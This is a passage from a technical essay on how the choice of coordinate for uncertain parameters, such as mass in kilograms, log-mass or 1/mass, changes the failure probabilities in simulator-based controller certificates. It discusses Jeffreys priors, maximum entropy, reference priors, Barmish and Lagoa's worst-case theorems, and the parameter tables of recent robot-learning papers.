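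Jeffreys's rule resembles Nitsche's proposal to count physically distinguishable intervals, and it is open to the same objection from Keynes, that it relies on a conventional scale. In a certificate based only on simulation, nobody measures the cart, so the measuring instrument is hypothetical. An engineer who assumed a weighing scale instead of an accelerometer could reduce the failure probability by a factor of about 90 without changing the cart, the controller or her knowledge of the mass.

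Invariance is also easy to achieve. The instruction "draw the mass uniformly in kilograms, then convert it" gives the same distribution in every coordinate, because it fixes the starting coordinate. *The General Formulation of Loss-Based Priors for Parameter Spaces* (2026) lets the analyst choose a geometry for the parameter space. It gets an invariant prior by using the Fisher information as that geometry, and attributes the invariance to how the geometry transforms between coordinates. Any other geometry that transforms the same way would also give an invariant prior, so invariance is not a reason to choose one over another.

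With several parameters, the Fisher information is a matrix, and the density is proportional to the square root of its determinant. If the planned measurement is a braking distance that depends on friction but not on mass, the determinant is zero everywhere, so the rule gives no joint distribution for friction and mass.

Many weakly measured parameters cause a different problem. *Maximizing the information learned from finite data selects a simple model* (2017) explains that the determinant measures volume in all dimensions at once. The weight the rule gives to an important parameter therefore depends on how much room the unimportant ones have to vary.

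In a larger experiment on the cart, the engineer plans to push it with a known force and record its acceleration and ten faint vibrations, all with the same constant noise. Each vibration is an unknown fraction of the acceleration. Each one multiplies the square root of the determinant by another factor of 1/m, so the density of the mass changes from 1/m² to 1/m¹². The probability that the cart weighs less than 0.11 kg rises from 9.2% to 65%, even though the ten added parameters don't affect braking.

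*Alleviating prior dependencies for DESI DR1 clustering fits through reparameterization* (2026), an analysis of a galaxy survey, uses Jeffreys's rule to avoid favoring any one choice of coordinates. It warns that in many dimensions the resulting density can have sharp peaks and reintroduce unwanted biases. *Information geometry for multiparameter models* (2021) concludes that in models with many parameters, the rule does not give a prior that is agnostic about the parameters, which an uninformative prior is supposed to be.

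### Maximum entropy

Jaynes's other principle was to choose the distribution with the greatest entropy among those that fit what we know. For a finite list of possibilities with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. If we know only the list, the entropy is greatest when all the probabilities are equal.

Jaynes gave a strong argument for the maximum entropy principle. Suppose someone repeats an experiment many times and we know the average result. Of all the frequencies that fit this average, the ones with the greatest entropy can arise in by far the most ways, so we should expect them if nothing else constrains the experiment.

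For a continuous parameter, it is tempting to replace the sum with an integral and maximize h(θ) = −∫ p(θ) ln p(θ) dθ. But this quantity depends on the coordinate. When φ = g(θ), the density of φ is p(θ)/|g′(θ)|. Taking the logarithm and averaging gives

h(φ) = h(θ) + E ln|g′(θ)|.

On the cart's mass range, the distribution that is uniform in mass has an entropy of 2.29 when calculated in mass and 0.94 when calculated in log-mass. The log-uniform distribution has an entropy of 1.53 in both. Each distribution therefore has the higher entropy in the coordinate where it is uniform. Robot-training methods that widen their sampling distributions by maximizing this kind of entropy also depend on the choice of coordinate.

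Jaynes recognized that the integral was the wrong quantity. He started from a finite list of points and let them become more and more closely packed, with a limiting density q(θ). The entropy then becomes

H = −∫ p(θ) ln(p(θ)/q(θ)) dθ,

apart from a constant. A change of coordinates multiplies p and q by the same factor, so H doesn't change. But now q, the reference measure, has to come from somewhere. If q is scaled so that its total is one, H is never positive, and it reaches zero only when p equals q. When only a range is known, maximizing entropy therefore returns the reference measure that the analyst put in. Jaynes says this himself, and he turns to transformation groups to find q.

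Maximum entropy is more useful when more is known. Suppose the manufacturer also knows that its carts have an average mass of 2 kg. The maximum-entropy distribution then gives a failure probability of 0.51% if the reference measure is uniform in mass and 2.2% if it is log-uniform. These probabilities differ by a factor of about four, compared with about twenty when only the range was known, but the choice of reference measure still determines whether the controller meets a 2% limit.

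### Reference priors

Reference priors are defined by how much we expect to learn from an experiment, so they don't need a reference measure. *Reference priors for high energy physics* (2010) measures this by the expected separation between the prior and the posterior. A prior already concentrated on a few values leaves little to learn. As the number of observations goes to infinity, the expected gain approaches all the information about the parameter that the prior lacks.

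*The formal definition of reference priors* (2009) chooses the prior that maximizes this missing information among those that fit what is already known. This is an appealing neutral starting point because it leaves as much as possible for the data to determine. The expected information gain also doesn't depend on the choice of coordinate.

But it does depend on the experiment. According to *A scaling law from discrete to continuous solutions of channel capacity problems* (2017), the reference prior usually approaches the prior from Jeffreys's rule as the amount of data grows. For the cart, the three measurements in the table would therefore give the same three failure probabilities as Jeffreys's rule.

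With limited data, the prior that maximizes the expected information gain almost always puts all its probability on separate points. Suppose the engineer plans one weighing, on a scale with an error of 5 kg. This prior then puts half its probability on 0.1 kg and half on 10 kg, because only the two extremes are far enough apart to distinguish. The controller fails at 0.1 kg, so its failure probability is 50%. With more planned weighings, the prior uses more points, spaced more closely, and the failure probability eventually approaches 0.10%.

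These discrete priors do solve the problem of irrelevant parameters. *Far from Asymptopia* (2022) compares them with Jeffreys's rule in models that describe the same data with more and more parameters. The extra parameters barely affected the information-maximizing prior. Under Jeffreys's rule, the expected information gain fell below one bit, the amount needed to answer a single yes-or-no question.

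If an engineer plans no measurement, none of this selects a distribution for her. Her expected information gain is zero under every prior, so every prior maximizes it.

### Priors without a likelihood

Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt (2017) argue in *The prior can generally only be understood in the context of the likelihood* that this reliance on a measurement is unavoidable. The likelihood is the part of a statistical model that gives how probable the data are for each value of the parameter. In their view, a probability distribution becomes a prior only when an analyst pairs it with a likelihood, and whether it is harmless depends on that pairing.

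Their main example is a survey of about 3,000 people, in which the proportion of daughters was 8 percentage points higher among the most attractive parents than among the others, with a standard error of 3.3 points. A uniform prior on the difference gives a 99.2% probability that attractive parents are more likely to have girls. But the proportion of girls at birth usually varies between populations by well under one percentage point. With a prior that reflects this, the best estimate of the difference is 0.007 points. Making the prior uniform on another reasonable scale would have changed almost nothing, so the error came from treating large differences as plausible, not from the choice of coordinate.

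A simulator certificate has no likelihood for the real cart's mass, so its failure probability is a prior predictive quantity, an average of an outcome over the prior before any data arrive. Gelman and colleagues warn that analysts who rely on such quantities should be ready to defend every detail of their prior. In one of their examples, making a prior ten times wider reduces the predicted probability of the data by about a factor of ten but barely changes the conclusions drawn from the data. Similarly, a wider mass range reduced the failure probability in the wheeled robot's certificate by a factor of eleven.

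One recommendation is to check whether a prior generates realistic data. An engineer can do this by sampling some carts and listing their masses before she runs the controller. If she samples 1/mass uniformly, about half of the carts will weigh less than 0.2 kg. Knowing that the cart has a steel frame and a battery is enough to reject that distribution, without deciding which coordinate is neutral.

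Once the parameter has been measured, the choice of starting distribution often stops mattering. Suppose the cart weighs 1.00 kg on a scale with a standard error of 50 grams. The dangerous masses, those below 0.11 kg, are then almost 18 standard errors below the measured value. Their probability is far below one in a billion whether the engineer started from a distribution uniform in mass, log-mass or 1/mass.

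## Does control theory justify uniform sampling as a worst case?

Control theorists have a defense of uniform sampling that doesn't require it to be neutral. Barmish and Lagoa (1997), in *The uniform distribution*, treated the distribution of the unknown parameters as unknown too. They defined a class of plausible distributions and proved that, under certain conditions, the uniform distribution gives the highest probability of failure in the class. Uniform sampling is then cautious if the true distribution belongs to the class.

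The aim was to relax classical robust control, which guarantees a requirement for every parameter value in a range, but often only for a small range. In their survey of the theory, *Distributionally Robust Monte Carlo Simulation*, Lagoa and Barmish (2002) compare the failure set in many dimensions to icicles. A few thin spikes reach toward the nominal values and limit the guaranteed range, although they take up very little of the volume. It might be worth accepting the small risk of failure in these spikes in return for a larger range. But Lagoa and Barmish acknowledge that measuring this risk by volume already assumes a uniform distribution.

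The survey's opening example shows how much this assumption can matter. A spring has a stiffness between 0.2 and 0.8, and a slowly varying force pushes on a mass attached to it. The average displacement per unit of force is 2.31 if the stiffness is uniformly distributed over that range, and 2.00 if precise manufacturing keeps it close to 0.5.

### Three assumptions about manufacturing

Barmish and Lagoa's class contains every distribution that meets four conditions. The parameters vary independently, and each stays within a known range centered on its nominal value. Deviations above and below the nominal value are equally likely, and large deviations are never more likely than small ones.

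The survey illustrates the class with a capacitor that has a nominal value of 50 µF and can be anywhere from 30 to 70 µF. The class includes a bell curve centered on 50 and cut off at the limits, a triangular distribution that peaks at 50, the uniform distribution, and the distribution in which the value is always exactly 50. It excludes distributions that cluster around 35 and 65 µF and those that tend to give values above 50.

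These assumptions are much weaker than assuming a complete distribution. An engineer doesn't need to know how wide the distribution is or whether it is a bell curve.

### Why the uniform distribution is the worst

The proof is short when there is only one parameter, whose deviation q from the nominal value lies between −r and r. Each density in the class is symmetric and never rises away from the center, so any thin horizontal layer of the area under its graph is an unbroken strip centered on zero. Each strip represents a uniform distribution between some −t and t, so every member of the class is a mixture of such uniform distributions. Shapiro (2004), in *Worst-case distribution analysis of stochastic programs*, bases his proof on this fact, which he credits to Khintchine.

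Let V(t) be the share of the interval from −t to t in which the controller fails. The violation probability of the mixture is a weighted average of the values of V(t), so it can't exceed the largest one. The engineer can therefore find the worst case by checking only uniform distributions on intervals centered on the nominal value. With several independent parameters, she can repeat the argument for each one, and the intervals become boxes. Barmish and Lagoa call this the Truncation Principle, because the worst interval may be narrower than the full range.

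Now suppose that the controller works throughout an interval around the nominal value and fails everywhere outside it. V(t) is zero until t reaches the nearer end of that interval and rises after that, so it is largest at t = r, where the distribution is uniform over the full range.

With several parameters, the result depends on the shape of the safe set, the parameter values for which the controller meets its requirement. Two conditions are each sufficient to make the full-range uniform distribution the worst in the class:

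- **Uniformity Principle:** the safe set is convex and symmetric, so that whenever a deviation q is safe, −q is safe too.
- **Unirectangularity Principle:** whenever a point is safe, so is the whole box that has that point and the nominal point as opposite corners.

Under the second condition, once a controller fails as one parameter moves away from its nominal value, it keeps failing as that parameter moves further. Widening the box therefore adds regions where failures are at least as common as in the regions already inside. A convex symmetric set needs a different argument, because the controller can fail and then recover along a single line. Shapiro uses the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, a theorem about volumes, to show that slices of such a set don't get larger farther from the center. He also extends the result from probabilities to average performance.

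The wheeled robot, which skids only in the light, slippery corner of its range, meets the second condition. If the nominal point is the center of the range, at 5.5 kg and 0.5, moving from a safe point toward the center never enters that corner. The violation probability under uniform sampling, 1/1080, is therefore the highest for any distribution in the class. If 684 uniform draws produce no failures, the resulting certificate of V ≤ 2% holds for every distribution in the class, with no extra runs.

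The warehouse where the robot skids on one trip in ten doesn't contradict the theorem, because its distribution of masses is outside the class the theorem covers. A fifth of the loads there put the robot's mass below 1.1 kg, and no distribution in the class gives those masses a probability above 1.1%.

### What the theory achieves in examples

The survey's main successful example is a system with twelve uncertain coefficients in the polynomial whose roots determine its stability. At the nominal values, one pair of roots is very close to the stability boundary. A classical result, Kharitonov's theorem, guarantees stability as long as every coefficient stays within 0.021 of its nominal value. Lagoa and Barmish allowed deviations of up to 0.03, about 40% more.

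They replaced stability with a stricter requirement that has a convex, symmetric safe set, drew a million samples uniformly, and estimated that the system is stable with probability at least 0.9969 under every distribution in the class. They then used the Unirectangularity Principle to raise this bound to 0.99936. For each of 100,000 draws, they applied Kharitonov's theorem to the box between the nominal point and the draw, and counted the draw as a success only if the whole box was stable. Counting stable draws under uniform sampling gave 0.99951, so extending the guarantee to the whole class lowered the estimate by only 0.00015.

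Another example is a least-squares problem with fifteen uncertain numbers. The classical guarantee covers deviations of up to 0.0112. If deviations can reach 0.018, about 60% more, the risk of missing the specification is about one in 10,000 for any distribution in the class.

The survey also includes cases where the full-range uniform distribution isn't the worst. In one, an amplifier circuit has two uncertain capacitances, one between 0.755 and 1.695 µF and the other between 0.75 and 4.55 µF, and its output must not exceed 96.3 volts. The circuit meets this limit with probability 0.691 if both capacitances are uniformly distributed over their full ranges, but with probability 0.486 if they are uniformly distributed within 0.17 and 0.275 µF of their midpoints, respectively.

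More precise manufacturing makes this circuit fail more often, because failures are more common near the nominal values than further out. The same would be true of the cart if its load resonated at masses between 5.5 and 5.6 kg. Uniform sampling from 0.1 to 10 kg would put 1% of carts in that band, but a factory that kept every cart within 0.55 kg of a nominal 5.05 kg, with masses spread evenly, would put 9% there.

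For average performance, the worst-case distribution can hold a parameter fixed. In the survey's example, a ladder of nine resistors, the three interstage resistors can deviate from their nominal values by 80% and the other six by 10%. If the concern is that the output is too high, the worst distribution fixes the three interstage resistors at their nominal values and draws the others uniformly. The average ratio of output to input voltage is then 0.1864, compared with 0.1554 when all nine are drawn uniformly. An engineer who sampled every resistor uniformly would underestimate how high the average could be.

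In such cases, the engineer has to search for the worst truncation. Lagoa and Barmish could do this on a grid for two capacitors, but say that the method becomes computationally intractable with many parameters.

### Objections to the conditions

Bai and colleagues objected in 1998 that convexity and symmetry are critical requirements, and that the safe sets in robustness problems generally don't meet them. The Unirectangularity Principle partly resolves this objection because it requires neither property.

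Another response in the survey is to make the safe set symmetric by keeping only the points whose mirror images are also safe. The delivery vehicle with twenty parcels, for example, has a nominal load of 101 kg and can't stop in time with more than 150 kg on board. The engineer also counts loads below 52 kg as failures, which makes the safe set symmetric and convex. This doubles the failure probability under uniform sampling from about one in 27,000 to one in 13,500, and the larger figure is an upper bound for the whole class.

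If uniform sampling lands in the smaller set with high probability, that probability is close to the true worst case. For a chain of four blocks with eight uncertain springs and dampers, the survey found a probability of about 0.99 for the smaller set, and the true worst case lies between 0.99 and 0.995.

The distributions may also be asymmetric. *Probabilistic enhancement of classical robustness margins* (2000) replaces symmetry with the weaker requirement that each density have a single peak. It proves a new version of the Truncation Principle and shows that, for a convex safe set, an engineer needs to check only finitely many distributions. A 2003 journal article with the same title also gives a way to estimate the risk when the safe set isn't convex.

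With one parameter whose density peaks at the nominal value but need not be symmetric, the same layering argument splits the density into uniform distributions that each start at the nominal value and extend to one side. If failures occur only at the lower end of the range, the worst distribution is uniform between the lower limit and the nominal value. When the nominal value is the midpoint, this distribution covers only half the range, so dropping symmetry doubles the worst-case failure probability.

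The independence assumption is harder to drop. The bound of one in 13,500 doesn't hold on days when one customer sends twenty identical parcels, because the load then exceeds 150 kg a quarter of the time. For parameters that vary together, the survey offers another class of distributions, in which the density depends only on the distance from the nominal point and never increases with it. The uniform distribution over a ball is the worst case in this class if every straight line from the nominal point to a safe point stays within the safe set. But to compute a distance that combines mass and friction, an engineer has to decide how many kilograms are equivalent to a friction difference of 0.1.

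### Two other worst-case criteria

Bai and colleagues also gave two justifications of their own for uniform sampling, and neither restricts the distribution to a symmetric class.

Suppose an engineer knows only the size of the failure set, for instance that it takes up 2% of the range. A sampling distribution may assign the set a probability above or below 2%, depending on where the set lies. Bai and colleagues proved that the uniform distribution, which always assigns exactly 2%, minimizes the highest probability the set could receive and maximizes the lowest.

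This result depends on how the engineer measures size. Any distribution can define size in the theorem, and Bai and colleagues remark that the worst-case distribution is "whatever distribution is used to define 'volume.'" If the failure set takes up 2% of the cart's mass range in kilograms, log-uniform sampling can give it a probability of up to 24%. If it takes up 2% of the range in log-mass, uniform sampling in kilograms can give it a probability of up to 9%. Each distribution is optimal for its own measure of size, so an engineer can't use the theorem to choose between them.

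Their other criterion is for finding the worst performance anywhere in the range. Suppose the performance changes by at most L for each unit of the parameter. One sample within ε/L of the worst point is then enough to find the worst value to within ε. Leaving aside the edges of the range, the argument is that any nonuniform distribution samples some region too rarely, and the worst point may be there. Uniform sampling therefore needs the fewest draws to cover every function that satisfies the bound, although that number grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

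A limit on change per kilogram is different from a limit on change per unit of log-mass or 1/mass. For example, the factor 1 − KT/m, which multiplies the cart's speed at each step, changes at a rate of 22 per kilogram near 0.1 kg and only 0.0022 per kilogram near 10 kg. As a function of 1/m, it changes at the same rate everywhere. An engineer who wants to search efficiently for the worst factor therefore has a reason to space her samples evenly in 1/m, but these rates give her no information about how common light carts are.

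### The capacitor in another coordinate

Barmish and Lagoa's class also depends on the coordinate. The range from 30 to 70 µF has its midpoint at 50 µF. In 1/C, the range is 1/70 to 1/30 and the midpoint is 1/42, so an engineer who works in 1/C and uses the midpoint as the nominal value gets a nominal capacitance of 42 µF.

A uniform distribution over C doesn't belong to her class. It puts only 30% of capacitors below 42 µF, so it isn't symmetric about her nominal value. Its density in 1/C is also more than five times as high at 70 µF as at 30 µF.

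No distribution belongs to both classes. Symmetry about 50 in C puts half of the capacitors below 50 µF, while symmetry about 1/42 in 1/C puts half of them below 42 µF. Both could hold only if no capacitors fell between 42 and 50 µF, which is impossible because both classes require the density to be highest at the center.

The engineer could instead keep 50 µF as the nominal value in both coordinates, but a distribution can be symmetric about it in both C and 1/C only if every capacitor is exactly 50 µF. Symmetry in C means that capacitors below 40 µF are as common as those above 60 µF, and symmetry in 1/C means that they are as common as those above 66.7 µF, so there can be none between 60 and 66.7 µF. Repeating this argument with other starting distances from 50 µF rules out every other value.

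The conflict has little practical effect when tolerances are narrow. A 50 µF capacitor with a 5% tolerance has a capacitance between 47.5 and 52.5 µF, and the midpoint in 1/C corresponds to 49.9 µF, close to the midpoint of 50 µF in C.

### Three worst cases for one cart

The cart's mass lies between 0.1 and 10 kg, and its controller fails below 0.11 kg. In each of the three coordinates, the midpoint is a safe mass and the safe masses form an interval around it. So the theorem applies each time, and its worst case is the distribution that is uniform in that coordinate.

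| Quantity with symmetric deviations | Mass at the midpoint | Worst-case failure probability | Worst case without symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| m | 5.05 kg | 0.10% | 0.20% |
| ln m | 1.00 kg | 2.07% | 4.1% |
| 1/m | 0.20 kg | 9.2% | 18% |

These worst cases don't contradict each other, because each is the maximum over a different class of distributions. But they are the same three failure probabilities the cart had under the three uniform distributions. The theorem's guarantee covers other distributions that are symmetric in the engineer's coordinate, but not the possibility that she chose the wrong coordinate.

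Knowing the nominal mass narrows the choice of parametrization but doesn't determine it. If the designers intended the cart to weigh 1 kg, the range from 0.1 to 10 kg is centered on that mass in ln m but not in m. The range is also centered on 1 kg in (m − 1)/(m + 1), the fraction of its velocity that a cart keeps after an elastic collision with a stationary 1 kg cart. Sampling this fraction uniformly gives a failure probability of 1.0%, compared with 2.07% for ln m.

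The spring example shows that the worst case in one coordinate can be better than every case in another. Among distributions symmetric in stiffness, the uniform one gives the largest average displacement, 2.31. At low frequencies, the displacement per unit of force is 1/stiffness, which runs from 1.25 to 5. Any distribution symmetric in 1/stiffness about the midpoint of that range gives an average of about 3.1.

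With resistors, switching from resistance to conductance can change the worst-case rule from holding a resistor fixed to sampling its full range uniformly. The simplest relative of the ladder is a 1-ohm resistor followed by a resistor R across the output, with R between 0.6 and 5.4 ohms. The output is the fraction R/(1 + R) of the input, and the worst case is the highest average output. If deviations are symmetric in R, that worst case is 0.75, reached when R is fixed at 3 ohms, while sampling R uniformly gives only 0.71. If deviations are symmetric in the conductance 1/R, fixing the conductance at its midpoint gives 0.52, while sampling it uniformly gives the worst case, 0.55.

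The parts of Barmish and Lagoa's assumptions that still hold after a change of coordinates are too weak to give a useful bound. If the engineer re-expresses each parameter separately, independent parameters stay independent, and half of the probability still lies on each side of the same nominal value. But if we knew only the median of the cart's mass, the failure probability could be 50%, because all of the probability below the median could fall on carts lighter than 0.11 kg.

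### When the factory settles the coordinate

We can sometimes tell from the manufacturing process which quantity has symmetric deviations. The capacitance C of two parallel plates is proportional to their area divided by the gap between them. If the factory controls the gap well but makes symmetric errors in the area, the deviations are symmetric in C. If it controls the area well but makes symmetric errors in the gap, they are symmetric in 1/C.

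Suppose a circuit fails when its capacitor is below 35 µF. The worst-case failure probability is 12.5% if the errors are in the area and 25% if they are in the gap. An engineer who knows how the factory works can choose between these figures and check her choice by measuring a batch of capacitors. She would also have the physical explanation Willems asked for, without having to specify the whole distribution of the errors.

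When a quantity must be positive and its uncertainty is large, symmetric deviations in the original units can describe that uncertainty poorly. Tanaka, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *An uncertainty model for positive-valued parameters with application to robust optimization* that the usual boxes and ellipsoids around a nominal value can then include zero or negative values. A design that has to work for every value in such a set may be overly conservative or may not exist.

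They measure deviations by the ratio z of the parameter to its nominal value, using the function z − ln z − 1. This function is zero at the nominal value and grows without limit as z approaches zero or infinity. If it is capped at 1, a nominal 50 µF capacitor can lie anywhere between about 8 and 157 µF. For their probability guarantee, they assume that each parameter independently follows a lognormal distribution, which is symmetric in the logarithm. A different kind of uncertainty therefore leads them to a different coordinate, which they also have to assume.

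Barmish and Lagoa's theorem therefore justifies uniform sampling in kilograms when a factory's cart masses, measured in kilograms, vary symmetrically around a nominal 5.05 kg, with large deviations no more common than small ones. The factory can test this by weighing carts. The theorem does not justify uniform sampling when the engineer knows only that a single cart's mass is between 0.1 and 10 kg, because that range gives neither a nominal mass nor a quantity in which deviations from it are symmetric.

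## What do robot simulations and controller certificates actually sample?

An engineer without factory measurements still has to choose a distribution for the simulator's parameters. Papers on robot learning usually list the range of each parameter in a table, often with its distribution. Tables from 2025 and 2026 rarely come with a reason for the distribution, but they contain enough detail to calculate the effect of a different one.

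### Multiples of a nominal value

*GOTT* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) trains robot hands in simulation to grasp household objects. At the start of each episode, it multiplies the object's nominal mass by a factor drawn uniformly between 0.5 and 3.0. It also draws every other parameter in its table uniformly. The stated aim of robustness and transfer to real robots explains why the mass is varied, but not why it is sampled uniformly in kilograms.

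Uniform multipliers make 20% of the simulated objects lighter than nominal, while log-uniform multipliers over the same range would make 39% lighter. A hand that failed only on these lighter objects, perhaps by knocking them over, would fail about twice as often in the log-uniform test.

The same table contains a modern version of the example Keynes took from von Kries. The objects' nominal density is 200 kg per cubic meter, so multiplying the mass amounts to drawing a density uniformly between 100 and 600. If Liu and colleagues had drawn the specific volume uniformly instead, 60% of the objects would have been lighter than nominal.

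They also had to choose whether to sample length or volume uniformly, as in van Fraassen's cube factory problem. They scale each object's length by a factor drawn uniformly between 0.96 and 1.04 and calculate its volume from the result. The choice hardly matters here, since half of the objects are smaller than nominal when length is uniform, and 48% would be if volume were uniform.

Liu and colleagues randomize the stiffness (how strongly a motor pulls a joint toward its target angle) and damping (how strongly it resists motion) of the motors in the hands. They measured the nominal values on the physical hands, then multiplied the damping by a factor drawn uniformly from 0.3 to 3.0, so 74% of the draws are above the measured value. An engineer who has measured the damping probably doesn't believe that the true value is almost three times as likely to be above the measurement as below it.

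This choice is defensible for training, because a training distribution is meant to produce a controller that works and doesn't have to describe anyone's beliefs. The problem arises when someone interprets a success rate under the same distribution as the chance of success on a real robot.

In *ViLoMan*, Tian, Hou and colleagues (2026) train a humanoid robot to walk up to a door and close it. They draw some multipliers uniformly and others log-uniformly.

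| Multiplier | Range | Published choice | Below nominal if uniform | Below nominal if log-uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues: object mass | 0.5–3.0 | uniform | 20% | 39% |
| motor stiffness | 0.5–2.0 | uniform | 33% | 50% |
| motor damping | 0.3–3.0 | uniform | 26% | 52% |
| Tian and colleagues: leg and waist stiffness | 0.5–2.0 | log-uniform | 33% | 50% |
| upper-body stiffness | 0.9–1.1 | log-uniform | 50% | 53% |
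| robot armature | 0.75–1.25 | log-uniform | 50% | 56% |
| door-hinge armature | 0.9–1.1 | uniform | 50% | 53% |

Both papers sample motor stiffness from half to double its nominal value, but one uses a uniform distribution and the other a log-uniform one. Stiffness falls below 0.6 times nominal in 6.7% of uniform draws and 13% of log-uniform draws.

Tian and colleagues don't explain why they draw some parameters uniformly and others log-uniformly, and the table shows no clear rule. Armature, the extra inertia a joint gets from moving parts such as a motor's rotor, is log-uniform for the robot and uniform for the door hinge. The width of the range doesn't explain the choice either. Upper-body stiffness varies by only 10% in each direction, so its log-uniform distribution is almost uniform. The friction coefficient under the robot's feet varies by a factor of four, from 0.3 to 1.2, but they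 draw it uniformly. As a result, 22% of the draws are below 0.5, compared with 37% under a log-uniform distribution.

The limits of a range can suggest which coordinate its author was thinking in. Limits of 0.5 and 2.0 suggest halving and doubling, which are equal steps in the logarithm, while 0.75 and 1.25 suggest subtracting and adding a quarter. On this reading, Liu and colleagues chose the limits for stiffness in one coordinate and sampled stiffness in another, and Tian and colleagues did the reverse for the robot's armature.

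An engineer can also randomize mass by adding a random amount to the nominal value. For a single robot this makes no difference, since adding a uniform amount between −5 and 5 kg to a 15 kg robot is the same as multiplying its mass by a uniform number between 2/3 and 4/3. The two methods differ when the same range is used for objects of different masses. Multiplying by 0.5 to 3.0 gives a 100-gram object a mass of 50 to 300 grams and a 1-kilogram object a mass of 0.5 to 3 kg. Adding up to 200 grams can triple the mass of the first object but makes the second at most 20% heavier.

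Liu and colleagues train on 16 objects and multiply each object's mass by a random factor. This treats uncertainty about a mass as proportional to the mass. That kind of reasoning leads to a log-uniform distribution, but they draw the factor uniformly.

Symmetry does support part of one entry in Tian and colleagues' table. They disturb gravity slightly, in a direction drawn uniformly over the sphere. No symmetry determines the size of the disturbance, which they draw uniformly between 0 and 0.1 m/s², so half of the disturbances are smaller than 0.05 m/s². If they had drawn the disturbances uniformly from the ball of radius 0.1 m/s², only an eighth would be that small.

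These choices affect the published results as well as the training. Tian and colleagues tested their controller on 106 sequences of movements, running five trials of each and drawing new parameters for every trial. The controller closed the door in 77.5% of the trials, which estimates its success probability under their particular mixture of distributions. A physical robot closed a door in 32 of 40 trials, or 80%. The close match is encouraging but weak evidence for the mixture, because the physical result is compatible with a true success rate from about 64% to 91%.

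### Two friction coefficients and one constraint

Jenelten, Ishtaweera and colleagues (2026) give a reason for a sampling choice in *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot*. Their robot rode a kilometer-long mountain-bike trail in Zurich at an average of 3.26 m/s, using a controller trained in simulation. During training they varied the coefficients of static friction, which limits the force the ground can exert before a tire starts to slide, and dynamic friction, which applies once the tire is sliding.

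Both coefficients range from 0.5 to 1.2, but static friction can't be lower than dynamic friction. On a graph with one coefficient on each axis, the allowed pairs fill a triangle that covers half of the square.

By default, the simulation software Isaac Lab draws the static and dynamic friction coefficients independently and uniformly. If the dynamic coefficient is higher than the static one, the software lowers it to the static value. This happens in half of the draws, so on half of the simulated surfaces the two coefficients are equal and a tire loses no grip when it starts to slide.

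Jenelten and colleagues changed the default because so many draws landed on this edge of the triangle. They draw dynamic friction first, uniformly over its whole range, and then draw static friction uniformly between that value and 1.2. They also considered spreading the pairs evenly over the triangle, which one can do by drawing both coefficients independently and discarding the forbidden pairs. They rejected this because it would lower the average dynamic friction.

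A fourth method, which is the mirror image of theirs, is to draw static friction first and then dynamic friction below it.

| Method | Static friction at most 0.7 | Dynamic friction at most 0.7 | Average static | Average dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the dynamic value (default) | 28.6% | 49.0% | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Dynamic first, then static above it | 4.5% | 28.6% | 1.03 | 0.85 |
| Discard forbidden pairs | 8.2% | 49.0% | 0.97 | 0.73 |
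| Static first, then dynamic below it | 28.6% | 64.4% | 0.85 | 0.68 |

The default leaves static friction uniform, so 0.2/0.7 of the draws, or 28.6%, are at most 0.7. If the engineer discards forbidden pairs, static friction is the larger of two uniform draws. It is at most 0.7 only if both draws are, which has probability 0.286², or 8.2%. With Jenelten and colleagues' method, when dynamic friction d is below 0.7, the probability that static friction is also below 0.7 is (0.7 − d)/(1.2 − d). When d is above 0.7, the probability is zero. Averaging over all values of d gives 4.5%.

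The table also shows a weakness in their argument against the even triangle. Under the default, dynamic friction is the smaller of two independent uniform draws, and it is also the smaller of the two when the engineer discards forbidden pairs. Its distribution is the same under both methods, so the default they replaced already had the bias they wanted to avoid.

Their own method removes this bias by moving static friction upward instead. Some shift is unavoidable. Static friction is never the lower of the two coefficients, so if both averaged 0.85, their difference would average zero and they would have to be equal in every draw.

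Suppose a controller crashes the bicycle whenever static friction is 0.55 or less. Its violation probability V is 7.1% under the default, 0.51% if the engineer discards forbidden pairs, and 0.26% with the method that Jenelten and colleagues chose. A certificate that V ≤ 2% would therefore be false under the default and true under the other two. The chance that all 684 runs avoid a crash, and so earn the certificate, would be 17% with their method and less than one in a billion billion under the default.

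Three of the four methods are uniform in some pair of coordinates. Discarding forbidden pairs gives a uniform distribution over the two coefficients. Drawing dynamic friction first gives a uniform distribution over dynamic friction and the fraction of the remaining interval that static friction covers, and drawing static friction first gives a uniform distribution over a similar pair. The default isn't uniform in any smooth coordinates because it puts half its probability on a line.

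So when a constraint links two parameters, an engineer who has already decided to measure friction by μ and to draw everything uniformly still has to choose a distribution. The parameter table wouldn't show this choice, because it would list the same two ranges for all four methods.

It isn't clear how much the choice of parametrization mattered for the bicycle. In simulation, controllers trained without any randomization performed about as well as those trained with it, apart from slightly lower speeds. But Jenelten and colleagues' evaluation turns all randomization off and sets friction to 0.85, the middle of the range, so it provides little information about slippery ground. The middle also depends on the coordinate, and would be a friction of 0.77 if calculated in log μ or 0.71 if calculated in 1/μ.

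They attribute most failures on the real trail to things the robot couldn't perceive, such as thin obstacles, rather than to the physics of riding. They also randomized fewer parameters over wider ranges than an earlier project with the same robot, because this made training easier to tune. These are sensible engineering reasons, and none of them requires the sampling distribution to describe the trail realistically.

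### Very wide ranges

Curtis and colleagues chose wide ranges so that they could compare training methods on problems that a controller can solve for only a small part of the range. In three of their simulated tasks (a cart balancing a pole, a four-legged "ant" and a quadcopter), masses run from 0.01 to 20 kg. Only 5% of uniform draws from this range are below 1 kg, compared with 61% of log-uniform draws.

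For a humanoid robot, the mass of each hand ranges from 0.01 to 30 kg. Two thirds of uniform draws produce a hand heavier than 10 kg, compared with 14% of log-uniform draws. For a quadruped, the body mass ranges from 0 to 200 kg. This range has no log-uniform distribution because it includes zero.

They score each controller by its coverage of uniformly drawn environments. Mass is the only random parameter in the quadcopter task, so we can calculate how much a different coordinate could change the score. The best method covered 1.0% of the range, a total width of about 0.2 kg. Drawing masses log-uniformly would have given a coverage of 40% if those are the lightest masses, from 0.01 to 0.21 kg, and 0.13% if they are the heaviest. The light end seems more likely, since a quadcopter's motors can lift only a limited weight.

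The ant task also has a single random mass, and the best coverage there was 5.6%. If log-mass were sampled uniformly instead, that figure could be anywhere from 0.8% to 62%.

### Distributions that a program learns

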